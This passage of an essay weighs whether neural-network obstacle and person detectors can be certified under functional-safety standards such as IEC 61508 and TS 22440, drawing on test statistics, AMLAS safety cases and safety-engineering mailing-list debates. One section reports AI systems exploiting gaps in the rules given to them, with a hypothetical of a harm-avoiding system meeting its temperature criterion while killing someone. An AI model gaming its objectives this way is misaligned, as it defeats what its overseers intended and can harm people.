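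With 100 equally common classes, completing the set takes about 519 draws on average. A class that makes up only one picture in a million takes a million draws on average to appear once, so rare obstacles still determine the length of the test. In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, the fuller report on the project, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) defend the classes as a way to show that the tests have covered the network's internal structure. This improves on a plain count, but it can't reveal a kind of obstacle missing from the database. Wiesbrock, discussing a method of this type, also says it is unclear whether such classes can be meaningful for more complex recognition systems.

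Most of the reduction in test pictures comes from assuming that the two channels fail independently. To show directly that the pair overlooks fewer than one obstacle in a million, engineers need 3 million pictures with no obstacle missed by both channels. They need only 3,000 pictures without a miss to show that a single channel overlooks fewer than one in a thousand. If the channels fail independently, engineers can multiply the two channels' rates to get one in a million.

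Littlewood and Strigini had called this assumption "unwarranted" for separately developed programs in 1993. Experiments had found that such programs fail together more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for all of them. Suppose 1% of obstacles appear in fog, and each channel overlooks a tenth of those and none of the others. Each channel then overlooks one obstacle in 1,000. Even if the channels fail independently in fog, both overlook one obstacle in 10,000, which is a hundred times the one in a million obtained by multiplying their overall failure rates.

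Gleirscher and colleagues test for independence instead of assuming it, but a test can be too small to reveal dependence. In the fog example, a test of 3,000 pictures would contain no joint miss about three times out of four. Testers who recorded the weather could find the problem sooner, but they would have to think of fog first.

The study also assumes that the rest of the software has no remaining systematic faults, because its developers follow the rules for SIL 4, and that pictures can be drawn independently and at random from the database. Under these assumptions, Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that the detector is "already certifiable today". A more cautious reading is that it would meet the SIL 3 limit if the channels are independent enough for the model to apply. Peleska and colleagues consider driverless high-speed passenger trains infeasible for now, since nobody has published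 reliable failure figures for camera detection above 120 km/h.

Work on cars is in a similar position. Fraunhofer's *Explainable Statistical Evaluation of an Automated Driving System Functionality*, a preview of a 2024 conference talk, describes the certification company exida's simulations of other vehicles cutting in on a motorway, with a target of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The simulated system missed the target by a wide margin over the full range of traffic conditions. It met the target only with diverse redundant subsystems and limits on the traffic conditions in which it could drive itself. Even that result depends on assumed distributions, because the carmakers would not release their fleet data for publication.

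### Whether a network's errors belong in the random budget

In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Braband (Siemens Mobility) and Schäbe (TÜV Rheinland) propose that an assessor treat a single network as a statistical model and give it part of the allowance that IEC 61508 reserves for random hardware failures. A frozen network misses the same pictures every time, but the pictures arrive unpredictably, so the misses can still have a rate. If the robot cell's network received half of the SIL 2 allowance, the required test would double to 6 million hours.

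They work through a small example. A program labels objects "left" or "right" by comparing one measured number with a threshold, and the measurements for each group follow a bell curve. Calling a "left" object "right" is dangerous. SIL 1 permits one failure in ten demands, so they allot a failure probability of 0.05 each to the hardware and the program. Half of the program's 0.05 covers the error itself, and the other half covers uncertainty about the curve, which the program has to estimate from samples.

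For that error, the threshold must be about two standard deviations above the average "left" object. The same division at SIL 4 would put it about 4.1 standard deviations above the average, and a sample of 1,000 objects would almost never contain one that far out. The safety claim would then depend almost entirely on the assumption that the distribution is a bell curve. Braband and Schäbe know the true distribution only because they chose it, and nobody has a comparable formula for pictures of people in a factory.

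They consider relying on operating experience instead, but find the necessary failure-free hours "hard to accumulate", as Ladkin does. For SIL 4 they quote 300 million hours, the same figure that Ladkin and Littlewood give, but for SIL 1 they quote 3 million, which is ten times Ladkin and Littlewood's figure. So they return to analysing the model and set other researchers a challenge. The challenge is to find checkable assumptions that would support a safety argument for a program that separates two classes of points on a plane, when the points are given but the process that produced them is unknown. If nobody can do this in two dimensions, they argue, at least some kinds of machine learning cannot be used for safety.

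Other engineers leave software out of the budget for random failures. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) calculates failure rates only for hardware, and relies on development measures matched to the integrity level to make software faults acceptably rare. This avoids the problem of test length, but gives no figure for how often the network fails to detect a person.

For systems that need a SIL now, Braband and Schäbe recommend a simple conventional checker that can block any dangerous decision by the network. In the robot cell, the light curtain could be that checker. The network could still plan the arm's movements around people, but the light curtain would perform the safety function.

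## What other safety engineers answer

Most of the engineers who have argued with Ladkin on the mailing list distrust neural networks too. They disagree with him mainly about where the evidence should come from and whether the existing standards still help.

### Failures that nobody has thought of

In the November 2018 exchange about "AI safety", Olwen Morgan told Ladkin that engineers could hardly even classify the ways AI fails, and would learn how to counter those failures only from experience of them. Ladkin replied "Not at all" and pointed to the risk assessment in IEC 61508. If engineers find in that assessment that a network's risk is unacceptable, they must remove the network or reduce the risk in some other way.

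Morgan saw a gap in this answer. Engineers can assess only the hazards they can identify, and AI is useful because it finds solutions that people do not, so it may also fail in ways that people never suspect. Morgan therefore wanted a database of cases in which AI systems behaved unexpectedly, whether or not anyone had been in danger.

The discussion started with a researcher's list of such cases. Dariusz Walter noticed that the systems on it had exploited gaps in the rules people gave them and seemed not to have broken any. He imagined a system that must not harm people and recognises harm by a change in body temperature. It might cut off someone's head and keep the body warm in a slow cooker. Rob Alexander, a lecturer at the University of York, added that people specified the wrong thing long before machine learning, which only gives them new ways to do it.

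Morgan's objection is fairly weak for the robot cell. The network has two outputs, so it can fail only by missing a person or by reporting one who isn't there, and the engineers know which failure is dangerous. They may not know what causes the misses, and a database could help them choose test pictures. The objection is much stronger when a network chooses the robot's movements, because nobody can list everything the robot might do.

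### Whether the law and the standards still apply

Les Chambers, who began his career with software for chemical reactors in the 1970s, thinks that learned systems are overtaking the standards. In June 2023 he predicted, in *AI and the virtuous test Oracle* (Chambers, 2023), that the bodies regulating safety-critical software would be "overrun and made redundant". He was answering Bertrand Ricque, a standardisation expert at the French company Safran. Ricque had seen no error rate in the car industry better than about 3.3 in 1,000, and wanted to wait to discuss acceptance until networks reached somewhere between one in 100,000 and one in 100 million. If a single frame decided each entry to the robot cell, an error rate of 3.3 in 1,000 would be 33,000 times the SIL 2 limit.

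Ricque also made an argument that did not depend on current performance. Safety engineers either define every system state that leads to a loss or keep a human in control. He thought that they cannot define every such state for a network, because its training set is finite and the situations it will meet are practically infinite, so the fraction covered is zero. This is a good argument against a complete specification but a poor one against testing on a random sample.

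Martyn Thomas replied to Chambers that people who create risks should have to control them and provide evidence that they have done so, and that "AI doesn't change that."

Chambers (2023) returned to the subject in August in *Elephants, dinosaurs and integrating the VLA model*, which discusses a Google robot called RT-2. When told to pick up the "extinct animal", the robot chose a dinosaur. Because Google could swap the robot's large language model for another, Chambers asked what an integration test would look like. He also asked where the standards explained how to engineer such a system safely.

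Ladkin thought the answer was obvious. Developers and deployers in the UK and Australia must reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which roughly means that any further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. The British regulator accepts that engineers can do this by following the standards for their sector and IEC 61508.

Chambers now knew which standard to use, but not how to apply it to a neural network. Chambers asked how anyone could prove to an auditor or a judge that the risks were low enough when a network determined what the system did. In his most practical advice on the subject, Ladkin replied that a developer is "screwed" unless they can show that the network has "limited scope for action", present a hazard analysis showing that this scope leads only to acceptable risk, and show that nobody could easily do better.

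Ladkin's advice works in the robot cell if the light curtain serves as a conventional checker, as Braband and Schäbe recommend, but not if the network itself is the safety function. Two possible outputs are a very limited scope, but one of them, "no person", can get someone killed if it is wrong. The advice explains how to build a safe system around a network, but not how to certify a network that performs the safety function.

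Phil Williams corrected Ladkin's summary of the law. Nobody in the UK has to use IEC 61508. It is a benchmark of good practice, and a developer who uses something else must show that it is at least as good. Williams thought the 2010 edition was already too old to be sufficient, and that the third edition probably wouldn't be sufficient either because of its treatment of cybersecurity. He thought new standards on AI might become accepted good practice, but he did not assume they would.

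Chambers had also cited the 2018 Uber crash. He said the car did not classify the victim as a pedestrian because the network made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Ladkin drew the opposite lesson. Both IEC 61508 and ISO 26262, its equivalent for cars, require a hazard analysis of the whole system and its parts, which he argued should have exposed the danger of dropping a detected object whenever its classification changed. Uber had also reportedly disabled Volvo's original detection system, which would probably have detected the victim. On this account, the standards were adequate and Uber didn't follow them. That is convincing for this crash because the dangerous rule was part of the design and engineers could read it. A hazard analysis would be less likely to find an error hidden in the trained weights.

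### The exchange of July 2025

Two years later Chambers repeated the challenge, citing a talk by Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead work on Tesla's Autopilot. Karpathy had described how neural networks had taken over one function after another, which Chambers summed up as "The neural network ate the code." Chambers asked how engineers could protect the public when 50 years of safety procedures were based on the assumption that people had written the code.

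Ladkin answered that this did not match his experience, because standards govern critical software in aircraft, cars and process plants, and governments won't license a vehicle that nobody has inspected. He added that code written by a large language model could not satisfy these standards, since IEC 61508 Part 3 alone has more than 50 requirements for documentation. But Chambers was mainly worried about neural networks that replace code, not language models that write it. On those networks, Ladkin largely supported Chambers, saying that nobody he knew could see how a deep network would meet Part 3. If carmakers use such networks anyway, the standard isn't controlling the networks that worry Chambers.

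Chambers replied that a separate safety system can shut down a chemical reactor because simple instruments reliably show its state, but a car has no such instrument. To know whether the road ahead is clear, the car's safety system must interpret video or laser scans, so it needs a black box of its own. Ladkin's advice about limited scope does not answer this argument. The robot cell is more like the reactor, because a beam across the entrance detects a person without having to recognise one.

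Chambers suggested certifying such systems by the volume and diversity of their training data and by the number of anomaly-free hours in a simulator. The amount of training data is a poor measure of safety, because a network trained on a billion pictures may still miss workers in grey coats. Simulator hours are better evidence, but they support a failure rate only under the testing conditions that Ladkin and Littlewood described.

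### Having to defend leaving AI out

In October 2025 the list discussed the specifications that committees were preparing for AI in functional safety. Kindermann (2025), who wrote in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, was head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs and was working on TS 22440. He, Chambers and two other members addressed their posts to the list or to one another, not to Ladkin.

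Kindermann expected that if an accident happened now, people would ask why he had taken the risk of using AI. One day they might instead ask why he hadn't used AI that would have prevented the accident. He reported that some people think this day will never come and others think it already has, perhaps for applications with simpler inputs than a self-driving car's.

The robot cell shows how this could happen. A light curtain guards the entrance, but it can't detect a worker who is already inside when a colleague restarts the arm. Suppose the arm is restarted with a worker inside once every two years, and a camera with a network misses one such worker in eight. The network falls short of SIL 1, which requires fewer than one failure in ten demands, but it still prevents seven accidents out of eight. If the camera is cheap, a manufacturer who leaves it out may fail Ladkin's own test under the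 law, which was that nobody could easily do better.

Kindermann did not want this to become an excuse for carelessness, though some people think risk reduction below SIL 1 needs little regulation. He had seen people put data into a system and cheer when it behaved well, and he wanted to ask them how they managed requirements and versions and what proof they had that the concept was valid.

Chambers, whose reply appears in full in a post by Bruce Hunter, called attempts to write functional safety standards for AI-driven guidance "fruitless". He thought that nobody fully understood why the networks worked, and he considered them demonstrably unreliable. In his view, the best way to reach SIL 4 was to "remove the AI black box altogether". This is stricter than both his suggestion in July and the position of Ladkin, who accepts enclosed networks. But Chambers also expected networks to become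 trustworthy eventually, and thought Waymo was moving towards that with expensive cars, many laser sensors and carefully mapped territory.

A week later Chambers explained why he didn't trust human supervision to cover the gap. He had worked on road tunnels, where engineers worry about drivers running into the back of a stopped queue. Motorway drivers come to assume that the traffic ahead will keep moving, and they react late when it doesn't. He thought that better networks would probably reduce these collisions eventually, but that governments were letting Tesla test immature ones on the public. A similar assumption could reduce the benefit of the extra camera in the robot cell, because workers who learn that it usually detects people may stop checking whether the cell is empty before they restart the arm.

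### A safety case for the robot cell

Engineers at York have proposed a more constructive answer, although they did not write it as a reply to Ladkin. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a way for developers to build a safety case for a machine-learning component as they develop it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The journal article *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2025) presents the method and discusses its use in healthcare, cars and aerospace.

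*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) explains AMLAS through a worked example on emergency braking for pedestrians. A developer who completes the six AMLAS stages has 34 pieces of evidence and arranges them in a diagram. The diagram divides the main claim, such as "the network detects people well enough in this cell", into smaller claims until each one rests on a document or a test result. Applied to the cell, Ladkin's position requires a specification of what the network must do, an analysis showing that the design does it, and a failure rate. The AMLAS stages partly meet each requirement.

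To set the scope, the engineers use the hazard analysis of the whole cell to decide what the network has to contribute. They might require it to report a person within four frames of an entry, and leave the controller to handle broken cameras. This sets a target for the network's failure rate but provides no evidence that the network meets it.

These engineers turn the target into requirements on performance and robustness. For example, the network must report any visible body part across the line, in any uniform, at any light level between two stated limits. People who know the cell then review the list, though nobody can prove that it is complete. Because the list describes people and conditions, it is a weaker specification than one that states which grids of pixels show a person.

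York's engineers acknowledge that safety requirements for machine-learning components are hard to specify. In their survey of the field, *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, Shahbeigi Roudposhti and Hawkins (2025) warn that traditional ways of writing safety requirements may not suit components that learn from data, especially in complex environments. Burton, Hodge and colleagues (2025), who studied a network that finds lane markings for a car, count traceable safety requirements among the most significant challenges in the field. If the requirements on the network were traceable, an engineer could follow each one back to the hazard it is meant to control.

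**Data.** The engineers state what the pictures must contain and check that they do. The pictures should come from a camera at the right height, include crouching workers and boots behind pallets, and have correct labels. In effect, the pictures supply the rest of the specification, because each label gives the right answer for one case. But a posture that nobody thought to photograph is missing from both the data and the specification.

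The developers choose a type of network, train it, test it on pictures they have set aside, and record why they made each choice. An assessor can use the record to find careless work, but it doesn't explain what the weights do, so it doesn't meet the demand for an analysis. It also doesn't show which of two networks to trust if they perform equally well in testing but would differ on a new uniform, as D'Amour and colleagues' networks differed on altered pictures.

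**Verification.** Testers who did not train the network run it on pictures the developers have never used. They may also prove limited facts about it, such as that changing a given picture's brightness by up to 10% never alters the network's answer. Such a proof is a real analysis, but it covers only that picture and its brighter and darker versions. A picture of the same worker one step to the left needs another proof. If the test pictures are a random sample of what the camera will see, the test gives a failure rate. But 3,000 pictures without a miss support only a limit 10,000 times looser than the cell's SIL 2 limit.

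In the deployment stage, the engineers install the network, test the whole cell, and watch for inputs unlike those in the data. The months of logging behind light curtains would belong to this stage. AMLAS has a place for this evidence in the argument but does not shorten the test.

A safety case can also become mere paperwork. In 2023 Ladkin cited the Nimrod, a British military aircraft whose safety case failed to identify the dangers of its refuelling system. He said that the public inquiry criticised the case as box-checking, and that the dangers were obvious even to the inquiry's head, who was not an engineer. Similarly, a developer could produce all 34 pieces of evidence in AMLAS for a network that still misses the boot behind the pallet.

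### What TS 22440 will cover

Part 1 of TS 22440 contains the requirements, Part 2 gives guidance and Part 3 gives examples. According to ISO/IEC, Part 1 covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard a system using AI, and AI that engineers use to design, develop or verify safety functions. In the robot cell, these would be a network that stops the arm, a light curtain that guards an arm moved by a network, and a language model that helps to write the controller's code. Part 1 therefore addresses the kind of code that Ladkin said in July 2025 was not provided for in the existing standards. Developers are to use it together with the functional safety standard for their field.

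According to BSI, the guidance in Part 2 applies to all types of AI unless otherwise stated, gives specific details on machine learning, and covers how security threats can affect safety.

Ladkin criticised TR 5469 for its picture of how AI fits into a system. He has been kinder to TS 22440, which he called "*much* more detailed", and he said that it tried to be more rigorous about the development and use of deep networks. Others remained unhappy with TR 5469. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues presented their investigation of it in Turin in November 2025 under the title *No safe AI standardization in sight at present*.

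TS 22440 was still unfinished in mid-2026. The comment period on Part 3 closed on 10 April, according to the Serbian standards institute's record, ISS's *ISO/IEC TS 22440-3 ED1*. In June, slides from ELISA, a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems, still listed TS 22440 as a draft. ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views of AI-based tooling* (2026) also points to an appendix on how to classify and qualify AI tools. The draft third edition of IEC 61508 refers developers of class II software to TS 22440 for their requirements, so they will have to wait for those requirements if the new edition comes out first.

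### What the engineers really disagree about

Few of these engineers reject Ladkin's description of the problem. A study on the website of ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, lists the same difficulties: AI applications generally lack a specification of the expected behaviour, their decision-making is opaque, and testing has limits.

Ladkin and York's engineers disagree about what can replace the missing evidence. Under AMLAS, York's engineers accept a reviewed argument about requirements, data and tests. Writing about ordinary software in 2011, Ladkin objected that nobody had reliably shown that a good process causes a good product. A defender of AMLAS could answer that IEC 61508 also relies on process, since nobody tests a SIL 3 program for 3,400 years. But the process in IEC 61508 includes a specification and code that people can check, and engineers using AMLAS don't have a complete version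 of either. AMLAS also gives no figure for how much each piece of evidence lowers the rate of dangerous misses, so an assessor can't convert a finished safety case into a SIL.

The engineers also disagree about what to compare the network with. A SIL sets a fixed limit for it to meet, while Kindermann compares it with the accidents that would happen without it. In the June 2023 discussion, Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University proposed comparing it with the person it replaces. He argued that the manufacturer should be liable for negligence if a reasonable person would have avoided the harm. He presented this as a minimum that courts could apply under existing law, not as a complete way to make AI safe.

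These comparisons can give very different answers. Suppose a careful attendant with a stop button would overlook one in 1,000 entries to the robot cell, and a network would overlook one in 10,000. The network would be ten times better than the attendant, and a factory that had neither would be safer with the network, but it would still miss people 1,000 times as often as SIL 2 allows.
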